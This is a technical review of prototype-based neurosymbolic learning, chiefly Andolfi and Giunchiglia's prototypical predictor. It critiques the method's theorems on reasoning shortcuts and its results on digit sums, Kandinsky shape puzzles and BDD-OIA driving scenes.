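Both new methods train a generator that turns a class description into artificial image embeddings. They generate hundreds or thousands of these for each unseen class and then train an ordinary classifier on them. Both still use class averages, but neither uses logical rules. RLVC pulls the artificial embeddings towards the average of the real ones, and AAVS adjusts the descriptions so that classes with similar averages get similar descriptions. Pu and colleagues also vary the descriptions at random, because a single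 description can't cover both a black-and-white Border Collie and an orange Rough Collie. FLPN's exceptions axiom addressed the same problem.

The quality of the descriptions can matter more than the method. RLVC's harmonic mean on CUB fell from 81.2 to 59.7 when it used only CLIP encodings of the bird species' names instead of 312 expert-chosen attributes. *CAST* (2026), which uses CLIP's text encoder to add new classes to existing classifiers, correctly classified 60–80% of the unseen animals but only 22–36% of the unseen birds, even with no seen classes among the possible answers. The paper's explanation is that the seen animals cover most of the broad attributes of the unseen ones, while fine distinctions between bird species often have no counterpart among the seen species.

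### Prototypes as training images

A network can also learn prior knowledge from pictures. *Informed Pre-Training on Prior Knowledge* (von Rueden, Houben and colleagues, 2022) uses "prototype" to mean an ideal example that exists before anyone collects data, such as the official symbol on a traffic sign or a digit drawn with a few straight strokes. The network first trains on these images until it has memorised them, then on real photographs as usual.

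With 592 real photographs of traffic signs, this raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.0%. The first phase used 100 slightly distorted copies of each symbol. Distorted copies of real photographs didn't help, so the benefit came from the symbols, not just the extra training. With 50 handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 77.6%. Pixel-by-pixel averages of the training digits lowered accuracy to 69.8%, which suggests that averaging works better in an embedding space than on raw images.

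The symbols mainly improved the network's later layers, whereas pre-training on ImageNet improved the early ones. The two worked well together, giving 41.7% with only 74 traffic photographs, compared with 28.5% for ImageNet pre-training alone. The method uses no logical formulas, and every real photograph still needs its own label.

### Whether the concepts are right

In all these experiments, each training image had its own class label, such as "tiger". Nobody trained PROTO-LTN or FLPN on labels that combine several concepts, such as the sum of two digits, so the experiments couldn't show whether prototypes prevent reasoning shortcuts. PROTO-LTN's axiom can't be applied to such data without modification, because it requires a class label for each image.

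FLPN's attributes are closer to a neurosymbolic predictor's concepts, because its training data list attributes for each class but not for each photograph. Manigrasso and colleagues checked the attributes only by eye. They plotted the attribute embeddings, which formed distinct groups, and looked at which parts of some randomly chosen photographs the network used for each attribute. They did not measure how often the attributes were correct, although they could have tried this on the bird dataset, which includes (noisy) attribute judgements for individual photographs.

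The attribute axiom gives little reason to assume that the network's attribute detections are correct. It covers only the attributes a class has, so a network that detected every attribute in every photograph would satisfy it. Adding the attributes each class lacks would rule this out, but the network could still confuse hooves with horns if the training animals with hooves were the same ones that had horns.

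High accuracy on unseen animals doesn't show that FLPN detects attributes correctly either. FLPN computes a zebra's prototype from the written description and compares it with the embedding of the whole photograph. It doesn't use the attributes it detects in the photograph for this comparison, so it can recognise a zebra correctly while getting the hooves and stripes wrong.

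## Training prototypes and rules together

Andolfi and Giunchiglia use prototypes on data in which most images have no concept labels. They train one network on a few labelled images and the rules together, and call the result a prototypical neurosymbolic predictor. The predictor computes concept probabilities from distances to prototypes. An existing method, such as DeepProbLog, semantic loss or Logic Tensor Networks, then turns these probabilities into a loss, as it would with the outputs of an ordinary network.

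### One round of training

The system has a separate embedding network, or extractor, for each group of mutually exclusive concepts. The ten digits form one group, so MNIST-EvenOdd needs only one extractor, which processes the two images one at a time. This extractor has four convolutional layers and turns each image into 64 numbers. Objects with a shape and a colour need two extractors. BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, so it needs 21 extractors.

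For digits, a round of training goes like this:

1. For each digit with labelled images, choose some of them at random as the support set and some of the others as queries.
2. Embed the support images and average them into prototypes.
3. Draw a random prototype for every digit that has no labelled image.
4. For each query, calculate minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct digit. This is the episodic loss.
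5. For the pairs labelled only with a sum, turn the distances to the prototypes into digit probabilities and calculate the rule loss.
6. Add the losses and take a gradient step.

Each round computes the prototypes afresh. In the published experiments, there were 100 episodes on labelled images for each pass through the training pairs.

Step 4 is a problem when each digit has only one labelled image, which is the setting that interests Andolfi and Giunchiglia most. That image goes into the support set, so none is left to use as a query. They nevertheless list one support image and one query per digit for this setting. If the same image fills both roles, the episodic loss only trains the network to spread the ten labelled images apart.

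To get around this, a variant of the method adds 223 altered copies of each labelled digit, made by rotating, shifting, scaling and bending it or adding noise. Each episode uses five support images and five queries per digit. The queries test whether the network recognises the same handwriting after a distortion, which is easier than recognising someone else's.

### Concepts without a labelled example

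A concept with no labelled example gets a prototype near the known ones, as long as its group contains at least two labelled concepts. Let μ be the mean of the known prototypes and R the distance from μ to the farthest of them. The new prototype is μ + ε, where each of the m coordinates of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

R² / χ²(m, p)

Here χ²(m, p) is the value below which the sum of the squares of m standard normal variables falls with probability p. Andolfi and Giunchiglia normally set p to 0.99, so the new prototype has a 99% chance of lying within distance R of the mean.

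For example, if the known prototypes are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), their mean is (1, 0) and R is 1. In two dimensions, χ²(2, 0.99) is 9.21, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of √(1/9.21), or about 0.33. If only one prototype were known, R would be 0 and the new prototype would have the same position as the known one.

The aim is to keep the prototypes apart without placing any of them too far away. Images might never come near a distant prototype, and the network could then merge several concepts at one prototype that happens to satisfy the rules. In 64 dimensions, random prototypes lie farther from the mean, relative to R, than the two-dimensional example suggests. Since χ²(64, 0.99) is about 93, a typical draw lies about √(64/93) R ≈ 0.83R from the mean, each in its own random direction.

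A randomly placed prototype contains no information about what its digit looks like. If 7 and 9 both lack a labelled image, their prototypes are interchangeable when training starts, and only the rules can distinguish them. When the network recognises a 3 in a pair labelled with the sum 10, the rule loss pulls the other image towards the prototype for 7. After enough such pairs, images of 7 may cluster around that prototype.

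This works only if the prototype stays fixed. The printed algorithm draws a new random prototype in every episode, but Andolfi and Giunchiglia describe the draw as an initialisation, which suggests they drew it only once.

### How the rule loss moves an image

The central theorem of the method (Theorem 4.1) describes how the rule loss changes the embedding of an image. Let z be the embedding, cₖ the prototype of concept k and yₖ the probability of that concept. The softmax score of concept k is −‖z − cₖ‖², and its slope with respect to z is 2(cₖ − z). The slope of a softmax probability is the probability itself times the difference between two things: the slope of its own score and the average slope of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. This average is 2(b − z), where

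b = Σⱼ yⱼcⱼ

Subtracting it from 2(cₖ − z) removes z, so the slope of yₖ is 2yₖ(cₖ − b). The chain rule then gives the theorem for any rule loss L:

∇L = 2 Σₖ (∂L/∂yₖ) yₖ (cₖ − b)

Andolfi and Giunchiglia call b the *centre of belief*. It is the average of the prototypes, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each concept. If the network assigns a probability of 1 to an image showing a 3, b is the prototype for 3. If it splits the probability equally between 3 and 8, b is halfway between the two prototypes.

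The formula is simpler with DeepProbLog's loss. Let rₖ be the probability of concept k given the rule and the label. Then yₖ ∂L/∂yₖ = −rₖ, so the gradient is 2(b − b*), where b* = Σₖ rₖcₖ is the centre of belief after applying the rule. A gradient step therefore moves the embedding in the direction from b to b*.

The earlier prototypes for 3 and 8, at (0, 0) and (2, 0), show how large the step is. An image at (0.5, 0) has a probability of 0.88 of being a 3 and 0.12 of being an 8, so b is (0.24, 0). The other image in the pair has a probability of 0.9 of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 7, and the label is 10. Two combinations fit:

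| First image | Second image | Probability | Probability given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.11 | 0.55 |

The label makes an 8 slightly more likely than a 3 and moves the centre of belief to b* = (1.10, 0). If gradient descent could adjust the embedding directly, a step of size 0.1 would move it by 0.2 × (1.10 − 0.24) = 0.17, to (0.67, 0), and raise the probability of an 8 from 0.12 to 0.21.

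This step is an improvement if the first image is a badly written 8. If the images actually show a 3 and a 7, and the network has misread the 7 as a 2, the step goes in the wrong direction. The prototypes help only as far as they make the initial readings more accurate.

The image's position doesn't appear in the theorem. An image at (0.5, 10) is far from both prototypes, but it has the same probabilities as the one at (0.5, 0) and gets the same push to the right. The rule loss can move an image across the boundary between two concepts without bringing it closer to the labelled examples.

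Corollary 4.2 applies the theorem to semantic loss. If tₖ is the probability of concept k given that the rule holds, the gradient is

∇L = 2 Σₖ [(yₖ − tₖ) / (1 − yₖ)] (cₖ − b)

A training step moves the embedding towards prototypes whose concepts become more probable under the rule and away from prototypes whose concepts become less probable. Andolfi and Giunchiglia interpret the factor yₖ in the theorem as a measure of how close the image is to each prototype, but this factor cancels in the corollary. Distant prototypes still tend to have little influence, because their yₖ and tₖ are usually both near zero. They can have more influence if the rule excludes nearly everything to which the network assigns a high probability.

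### The same gradient in an ordinary network

Andolfi and Giunchiglia argue that an ordinary network lacks this kind of update, because its reaction to an unlabelled image depends only on the rule loss. They illustrate this with a picture of a dog and rules such as "dogs and cats are mammals". With prototypes, the errors for dog, cat, duck and shark are about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005, so the nearest prototype matters most. For an ordinary network, they give errors of about 1.0 for all four.

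The comparison appears to measure the two networks at different points. The figures for the ordinary network are errors at its outputs, while the theorem is about the embedding, one step further back, where the chain rule has already multiplied each error by yₖ. Two networks with the same probabilities always have the same errors at their outputs, because the rule loss depends only on those probabilities.

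At the embedding, an ordinary network has a gradient of the same form. Its final layer gives concept k the score wₖ·z plus a bias, and the slope of this score with respect to z is wₖ. The same derivation gives

∇L = Σₖ (∂L/∂yₖ) yₖ (wₖ − Σⱼ yⱼwⱼ)

Substituting wₖ = 2cₖ turns this into Theorem 4.1, because a prototypical classifier is a linear classifier with tied weights. In the example, the equivalent linear layer has weights (0, 0) for 3 and (4, 0) for 8. The average weight changes from (0.48, 0) to (2.20, 0) once the label is known, and a step of size 0.1 moves the embedding by 0.17, as before.

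The two networks differ in what else the step changes. The linear layer's weights are free parameters, so the rule loss adjusts them too. In the example, the weight vector for 8 changes by 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.12) × (0.5, 0), or about (0.02, 0), and its bias rises by 0.04. The weights and bias for 3 change by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The network then assigns every image with a similar embedding a slightly higher probability of being an 8. Thousands of such steps can make it classify a whole cluster of threes as eights, even if their embeddings don't change.

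A prototypical network has no weights to adjust in this way. To classify threes as 8s, it would have to move them away from the labelled 3 and towards the labelled 8, even though they look more like the 3.

The rule loss can also move the prototypes if its gradient passes through them to the support images. In the example, it would move the prototype for 8 from (2, 0) to about (1.87, 0), closer to the ambiguous image. But the prototype can move only if the labelled eight moves with it.

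An ordinary network can also learn from the labelled images, through an extra term in its loss. That term penalises a wrong answer on the labelled 3 but doesn't fix the weights of the final layer, so the network first has to learn the link between each digit's name and its labelled image. A prototypical network with one labelled image per digit has this link built in. Its advantage comes from that link, not from the form of the gradient.

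### Which relabellings remain

Proposition 5.1 gives the number of ways a prototypical neurosymbolic predictor can fit its training data perfectly. It extends the counting formula of Marconato and colleagues and keeps its two assumptions, that each image determines its concepts and that each combination of concepts has exactly one label. It adds a third assumption, *separability*, which requires all images that share a concept to have embeddings closest to the same prototype, and different concepts to have different prototypes. Separability still allows a prototype to be named after the wrong concept.

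As before, α is a relabelling, β gives the label of a combination of concepts, and supp(G) is the set of combinations in the data. If Hᵢ is the set of concepts in group i that have a labelled example, the new count is

Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{ for every g in supp(G): β(α(g)) = β(g), and α(g)ᵢ = gᵢ if gᵢ is in Hᵢ }

A relabelling now has to preserve the training labels and also give the correct name to every concept that has a labelled example. The published formula has "and" where this version has "if", but the proof makes sense only with "if". Read literally, the "and" version would require each digit in the data to equal all the labelled digits at once, so no relabelling would qualify.

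In MNIST-EvenOdd, the sums alone are consistent with 36 relabellings of the digits, one for each choice of the shifts a and b. Labelling one even digit forces a to be 0, which leaves six relabellings. Labelling a second even digit rules out none of these six, but labelling one odd digit forces b to be 0 and leaves only the correct relabelling. Two labelled images, such as a 4 and a 9, are therefore enough to determine the labels of all ten digits.

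The set A is smaller if the extractor is disentangled, meaning that each predicted concept depends only on the corresponding true concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia say that, given independent predictions, their design guarantees this because every group has its own extractor. That is true for the digits, since the extractor sees one image at a time. In a street scene, however, all 21 extractors receive the same description of the whole scene, so the one for pedestrians can still respond to a red light even though it is a separate network.

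### What separability already assumes

For the digit pairs, the argument for the method has four premises:

1. Every image shows one digit, and every pair has one correct sum.
2. All images of a digit are closest to the same prototype.
3. The network classifies the labelled images correctly.
4. The network predicts all the training sums correctly.

If all four premises are true, and the labelled images include an even and an odd digit, the network classifies every digit correctly. The first premise is nearly true of MNIST. The third holds automatically with one labelled image per digit, unless two prototypes coincide, because each image lies exactly on its prototype. The fourth describes successful training. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which is the main part of separability.

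Under this premise, all fours are closest to the same prototype, so if the labelled 4 is closest to the prototype for 4, every 4 is classified correctly. When all ten digits have a labelled image, as in the main setting of the digit experiments, this conclusion follows without the rule of addition. If the rules help in that setting, they must do so by making separability true.

The premise would leave the same number of relabellings for an ordinary network as for one with prototypes. If an ordinary network assigns every 4 to the same class and correctly classifies one labelled example of a 4, it classifies every 4 correctly.

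Andolfi and Giunchiglia point out that they need only one label per concept to reach the count that Marconato and colleagues reached by labelling every occurrence of a concept. But the relabellings in both formulas treat all images of a digit alike, so in them one labelled 4 has the same effect as a thousand. Labelling every 4 is useful because a real network may treat some 4s differently from others. The proposition doesn't cover that possibility, so it doesn't show that prototypes solve the problem.

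The published assumption also requires different digits to go with different prototypes. This condition is strong even without labels. By the count in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, it leaves only one shortcut in MNIST-EvenOdd, and one labelled image of any digit would rule that shortcut out. The argument from a labelled 4 and a labelled 9 doesn't need this condition, but it matters for tasks with fewer labels. The training sums don't enforce it, because shortcuts that merge several digits fit the sums perfectly.

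### What could make separability true

The training loss does not guarantee separability. A network could classify the ten labelled images correctly and all other images according to one of the 35 shortcuts. It would still get nearly all the sums right, since the ten labelled images would affect at most a few of the 6,720 training pairs.

This solution is unlikely because the network would have to separate the labelled 4 from other fours that look almost the same. The strength of this safeguard depends on how much the network magnifies small differences. Let D be the distance from the prototype for 4 to the nearest other prototype, and suppose that the network never magnifies the difference between two images by more than a factor of L. With a single labelled 4, every image that differs from it by less than D/(2L) must be closer to the prototype for 4 than to any other. If D is 2 and L is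 4, this covers all images within a distance of 0.25. Scaling up the embeddings doesn't enlarge this region, because doubling all the coordinates doubles both D and L.

Altered copies of the labelled image extend the protected region to shifted and rotated versions of the same 4. Differently shaped fours may lie outside it, and for these the rules can help. Imagine that the network classifies a share s of the fours and sixes as fives and the rest correctly. Two fives add up to 10, as do a 4 and a 6, but a 5 with a 4 or a 6 does not. If the pairs are random, the sum is right with probability

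s² + (1 − s)²

This is 1 if s is 0 or 1, but only 0.5 if s is one half. The rule therefore penalises a network that gives different names to images of the same digit, which pushes the network towards the second premise. However, it does not favour the correct name. Moving s further from one half improves the sums, whether s starts above or below it.

In this simplified case, the prototypes only have to classify most of the images correctly early in training, and the rules can then correct the rest. With several competing shortcuts, the threshold would be different, but early training would still determine the outcome. This may be why *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* trains its prototypical network on the labelled images alone before adding the rule-based loss.

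The same paper also reports that some training runs still collapsed into shortcuts when prototypes were combined with semantic loss and one labelled image per digit. Every digit had a labelled example, so separability is the assumption most likely to have failed.

### When one labelled image is not enough

A single image represents a concept poorly when the concept comes in several forms. If the labelled 7 has no bar, barred sevens may start out closer to the prototype for another digit. The rule can correct this when the network recognises the other digit in the pair, but not if most sevens have a bar and the network initially classifies them all as the same wrong digit.

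Yes-or-no concepts are harder still, because one of the two prototypes has to represent the absence of something. Scenes without a pedestrian include empty motorways, crowded junctions and car parks, and there is no obvious reason for them all to lie closer to their own average than to the prototype for scenes with a pedestrian. For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia used 126 images labelled with all 21 concepts, instead of one image per concept.

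Some of the driving labels also conflict with the assumption that an image determines its concepts. The annotators marked a pedestrian only if the pedestrian was the reason the car stopped. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames with people crossing the road, but only one is labelled "pedestrian", because in the other the car is stopping for a red light. In another frame, the label refers to a rider who has already moved away. The network would need the preceding frames to predict this label, and labelling more single frames can't supply that information.

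## Tests on digits, shapes and road scenes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested their method on three tasks: adding handwritten digits, comparing patterns of coloured shapes, and explaining what a car should do in traffic. On the first two, networks with prototypes recognised most concepts correctly after training on very few labelled examples. On the road scenes, the networks did about as well as random guessing.

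All three tasks come from rsbench, a suite by Bortolotti and colleagues of tasks that allow reasoning shortcuts. It supplies the data, the rules, and code for measuring concept quality. It also includes a tool that counts a task's shortcuts before training, which works for every task in the suite except the road scenes.

### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It can mislead when a class is rare, because a network that never detects pedestrians is 99% accurate if only 1% of frames contain them.

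The F1 score of a class avoids this problem. It combines precision P, the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct, with recall R, the share of the class's members that the network finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the test set contains 100 sevens and the network classifies 90 images as sevens, 80 of them correctly, precision is 0.89, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.84. For digits and shapes, rsbench averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For the road scenes, it averages the F1 scores of 21 yes-or-no concepts.

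*Concept collapse* is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of concepts and p is the number that the network predicts at least once. If a network classifies every digit as a 3, a 5 or a 7, its collapse is 0.7, while one that uses all ten digits has a collapse of 0, even if it gets every image wrong.

Marconato and colleagues therefore warn that collapse can't detect every shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues found an example in a task whose label depends on whether the number of ones among four handwritten bits is odd. Swapping 0 and 1 in all four places never changes the label. DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels right but only 51% of the bits, with a collapse of 0.01.

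Detecting a shortcut requires both label and concept scores, because a network that takes one gets the labels right but the concepts wrong. If it gets both wrong, it has failed to learn the task.

### One labelled image per digit

The digit task was MNIST-EvenOdd, whose 16 training pairs allow 35 shortcuts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one randomly chosen image of each digit. The training pairs had only their sums as labels. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds and obtained these average F1 scores:

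| Method | Digits, plain | Digits, with prototypes | Sums, plain | Sums, with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| CCN+ | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The plain systems had no labelled digits. Their collapse was between 0.67 and 0.79, close to the 0.7 for the two shortcuts that use only three digits. With prototypes, collapse was 0 for all four methods, and the digit scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05.

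With one labelled image per digit, the network must have learned most of the variety of handwriting from the sums. Adding distorted copies of the labelled images made little difference, with the digit score rising from 0.95 to 0.97 for Logic Tensor Networks and staying at 0.98 for semantic loss. In another experiment, the prototypical networks recognised digits better as the researchers increased the number of training pairs from 10% to 100% of the full set. Ordinary networks trained on the same labelled images gave very different results from one run to the next. The researchers ran no test with the labelled images alone, which would have shown exactly how much the sums contributed.

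The test pairs seem to repeat digit combinations from training, although Andolfi and Giunchiglia write that the combinations are new. In their results, the plain network with semantic loss got 99% of the sums right while recognising only 8% of the digits. A network can do this on combinations it has trained on, but most shortcuts get every pair of an even and an odd digit wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues also list the 960 test pairs separately from another 5,040 pairs with new combinations.

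The prototypical network should recognise digits equally well in new pairs, because it processes each image separately. If it recognises 98% of digits, it should get about 0.98² = 96% of new sums right. The 2025 experiments don't test this.

### Why one label score fell

With semantic loss, adding prototypes lowered the F1 score for sums from 0.99 to 0.74. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute this to how the method uses rules. DeepProbLog gives probability only to answers that satisfy the rules, whereas semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks allow occasional mistakes. But semantic loss also allowed mistakes without prototypes, when the score was 0.99.

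The drop may come mostly from how the score is averaged, since accuracy on the sums fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. The test pairs always add up to 6, 10 or 12. If the network misreads a 4 as a 9 and predicts 15, then 15 can enter the average as a fourth class, with an F1 score of zero because it is never the right answer. If the three real sums have an average F1 of 0.98, the overall score is (3 × 0.98 + 0) / 4, or about 0.74.

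The results for abductive learning fit this explanation even better. Its most successful version, which also trained on labelled images, recognised 95% of the digits and got 90% of the sums right, as expected, since 0.95² is about 0.90. Yet its F1 score for sums was only 0.17, roughly the average of three good scores and fourteen zeros. Andolfi and Giunchiglia interpret the low score as a sign that the concepts are poorly aligned with the task of predicting sums, but the accuracy figures don't support this.

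### Shapes and colours

The second task, Kand-Logic, is named after the painter Wassily Kandinsky. Each puzzle has three images with three shapes each. Each shape is a square, circle or triangle and is red, yellow or blue. The label is 1 if all three images follow the same pattern in shape or in colour. The possible patterns are "all the same", "exactly two the same" and "all different". For example, the label is 1 if the first image has two circles and a square, the second has two triangles and a circle, and the third has two squares and a triangle, whatever their colours.

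The rule depends only on which shapes or colours match, not on their names. A network could classify every circle as a square and every square as a circle without changing any label. The three shape names can be assigned in six ways, and so can the three colour names, which gives 36 combinations. A network could also classify shapes as colours and colours as shapes, which doubles the total to 72. More puzzles wouldn't distinguish between these solutions, so a system without labelled examples can find the right names only by luck.

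Andolfi and Giunchiglia used nine labelled shapes, one for each combination of shape and colour. Before the main training, they trained YOLO, an object detector, on altered copies of these examples. The detector found the nine shapes in each puzzle, then one extractor classified them by shape and another by colour. The networks therefore didn't have to learn from the puzzle labels how to separate the objects. The plain systems in this comparison also used the same detector and separate extractors for shape and colour.

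| Method | Concept F1, plain | Concept F1, with prototypes | Label accuracy, plain | Label accuracy, with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Semantic loss | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The plain systems' label accuracy of 0.50 is no better than chance. DeepProbLog and semantic loss also had a label F1 of 0.33, the score of a system that gives the same answer to every puzzle. These networks hadn't taken reasoning shortcuts, because a shortcut would have got the labels right. The rise from 0.25 to 0.94 therefore shows that prototypes helped the system learn the task, but not that they prevented a shortcut.

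Bortolotti and colleagues did find what looks like a shortcut on Kand-Logic, where their version of DeepProbLog had a label F1 of 0.87 but a concept F1 of 0.25. They trained for up to 40 passes through the data. Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained for only 10, which may be why the plain systems in their later study didn't learn to predict the labels.

With prototypes, DeepProbLog's labels were more accurate than expected from its concept predictions. If 6% of the concept predictions were wrong at random, all nine shapes in a puzzle would be right only 57% of the time (0.94⁹ ≈ 0.57), and many more than 1% of the labels would be wrong. Most of the errors must therefore leave the pattern unchanged. The detector may list the shapes in an image in a different order from the annotations, which would count as a concept error but wouldn't affect the label.

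### Concepts without examples

To find out how much the method depends on having an example of every concept, Andolfi and Giunchiglia removed all labelled examples of one or two randomly chosen concepts. They gave these concepts random prototypes near the known ones and repeated each test five times. These are the concept F1 scores on Kand-Logic:

| Concepts without examples | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
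|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Two | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The scores stayed above those of the plain systems, but the rules don't seem to have recovered the missing concepts. Suppose yellow has no example, and the network classifies every yellow shape as blue but makes no other mistakes with colours. If the three colours are equally common, the F1 scores are 1 for red, 0.67 for blue and 0 for yellow, an average of 0.56. If the F1 score for shapes is still 0.94, the overall average is 0.75, which is higher than any of the three methods scored.

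The rule could in principle have helped, because a network that classifies yellow as blue detects two matching colours in an image that has three different ones, and so often predicts the wrong label. But the network could have learned from these errors only if the random prototype for yellow had attracted the yellow shapes early enough.

On the digits, two labelled images were enough to beat the plain systems, and scores rose as more digits had examples. The counting formula for prototypical predictors implies that one even and one odd digit should be enough to identify all ten. Any six labelled digits include both kinds, since there are only five of each, yet the position of the random prototypes mattered most when the other four were unlabelled. Semantic loss did best when the random prototypes were close to the average of the known ones and worse when they were spread farther out. The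 formula assumes that all images of a digit already lie nearest to the same prototype, and training apparently didn't always achieve this.

### Separating labels, extractors and prototypes

The plain systems had neither labelled examples nor prototypes, so the first comparisons can't show which of the two made the difference. Andolfi and Giunchiglia therefore also gave the labelled examples to ordinary networks. In *pre-training*, a network learned from the labelled examples and their altered copies before training with the rules.

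On Kand-Logic, they also compared one extractor for both shape and colour with a separate extractor for each. This table shows the concept F1 scores:

| Training | Extractors | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Shared | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Rules only | Separate | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Pre-training, then rules | Shared | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
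| Pre-training, then rules | Separate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Prototypes and rules | Separate | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Separate extractors didn't help without labelled examples, presumably because separating shape from colour doesn't establish which colour is called "red". Labelled examples alone raised the scores to between 0.56 and 0.58, and adding separate extractors raised them to at least 0.90. Prototypes then added at most 0.03.

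Prototypes had more effect on the labels than on the concepts. Compared with pre-training and separate extractors, they raised label accuracy from 0.81 to 0.99 with DeepProbLog, from 0.77 to 0.88 with semantic loss and from 0.76 to 0.79 with Logic Tensor Networks. A small improvement in concepts can matter because the label depends on many of them.

Some of the ordinary networks might have done better with other training settings. When they kept training on the labelled examples alongside the rules after pre-training, their label accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.61. Andolfi and Giunchiglia do not explain why more correct information made these networks worse, which is surprising.

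On the digits, prototypes had a clearer advantage. The researchers also tried *alternating pre-training*, in which the network trains on the labelled images once before each pass through the sums. This is the closest match to how the prototypical networks train. The table shows the average F1 score for digits and the standard deviation across runs:

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
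|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| Pre-training, then rules | 0.55 ± 0.28 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.39 ± 0.25 |
| Pre-training, then rules and labelled images | 0.81 ± 0.26 | 0.71 ± 0.29 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Alternating pre-training | 0.81 ± 0.33 | 0.94 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.26 |
| Prototypes and rules | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |

With semantic loss, alternating pre-training came close to prototypes. With DeepProbLog, alternating pre-training's average of 0.81 would fit eight runs scoring near 0.97 and two near 0.15. An ordinary network can therefore learn the right digits from one labelled image of each, but it doesn't do so reliably. CCN+ also did best with prototypes, at 0.95, against 0.56 for alternating pre-training and 0.22 for a single round of pre-training.

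The reliability of the prototypical networks fits the theory that a prototype can't drift away from the labelled images the way an ordinary final layer can. But in a 2026 rerun of the method, some runs still ended in shortcuts.

The digit experiment also changed more than the final layer. The prototypical networks used the four-layer image network of Snell and colleagues, while the ordinary ones used a different design from rsbench. Bortolotti and colleagues say this design processes each digit individually, but their printed list of layers shows both images entering as a single input. If the ordinary networks did process both images together, they had far more shortcuts, and some of the gain would come from processing the images separately. Testing the four-layer network with an ordinary final layer would show how much the prototypes contributed.

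### Reasons for driving decisions

BDD-OIA requires a system to predict which of four actions a car can take and why. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, built the dataset from 22,924 five-second video clips, chosen to include at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowdworkers marked the possible actions and picked the reasons from a list of 21, such as "traffic light is green" and "solid line on the left".

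In the neurosymbolic version, these reasons are the concepts and the actions are the labels. One rule allows the car to move forward if the light is green, the traffic ahead is moving or the road is clear. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) also gives the rule for turning left. There must be a reason to turn, such as a left-turn lane or a green light for left turns, and nothing to prevent it, such as an obstacle or a solid line on the left.

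Andolfi and Giunchiglia didn't train their extractors on the raw images. An existing object-detection system first turned each frame into 2,048 numbers, and 21 extractors, one per concept, then used these numbers. Of about 16,000 training frames, 126 had labels for all 21 concepts. The researchers tested only DeepProbLog on this task. All three versions below have a separate extractor for each concept:

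| Measure | Plain | Trained on the 126 frames, without prototypes | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept F1 | 0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.11 ± 0.17 | 0.16 ± 0.15 |
| Concept accuracy | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Concept collapse | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Label accuracy | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Label F1 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

A plain system with a shared extractor had nearly the same scores, including a label accuracy of 0.76. In their abstract, Andolfi and Giunchiglia count this task among those with significant improvements in learning the right concepts. The concept F1 doubled, but the increase of 0.08 is smaller than the reported spread of either score.

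Guessing without using the frames could work about as well as using prototypes. A concept is present in 12% of training frames on average, from 0.6% for "no lane on the left" to 34% for a green light. If a concept is present in a share f of the frames and a system guesses "present" with probability q, the expected F1 is roughly 2fq / (f + q). With q = 0.37 for every concept, the average F1 is about 0.15 and the accuracy is 0.60, almost the same as with prototypes. Marking every concept as present in every frame would give a higher F1, about 0.20. These figures assume the test frames have the same mix of concepts as the training frames.

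The lower collapse also does not show that the concepts are right. For BDD-OIA, rsbench treats each combination of the 21 answers as a separate concept when it calculates collapse. A system that guesses at random produces many different combinations, so its collapse can be low too.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia point out that most concepts are usually absent, so the other systems gain accuracy by often predicting "absent". This is a fair explanation of the concept accuracy, since always answering "absent" would be right 88% of the time. It is less convincing for the actions, because their F1 score also fell from 0.61 to 0.41.

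### Problems with the driving annotations

An image doesn't always show the reason for its annotation, as with the rider who has already moved away. The crowdworkers annotated video clips, but each image is only the final frame of its clip, as *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. Some frames are also labeled both "move forward" and "stop", which the rules don't allow.

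The concepts are also very unevenly distributed. The images contain eight pedestrians on average, but only those who affected the car's decision count as obstacles, so "person" appears as an obstacle in only 116 of 16,080 training frames. A prototype for this concept has to represent people who matter to the driver rather than people in general, and it may have only a few examples.

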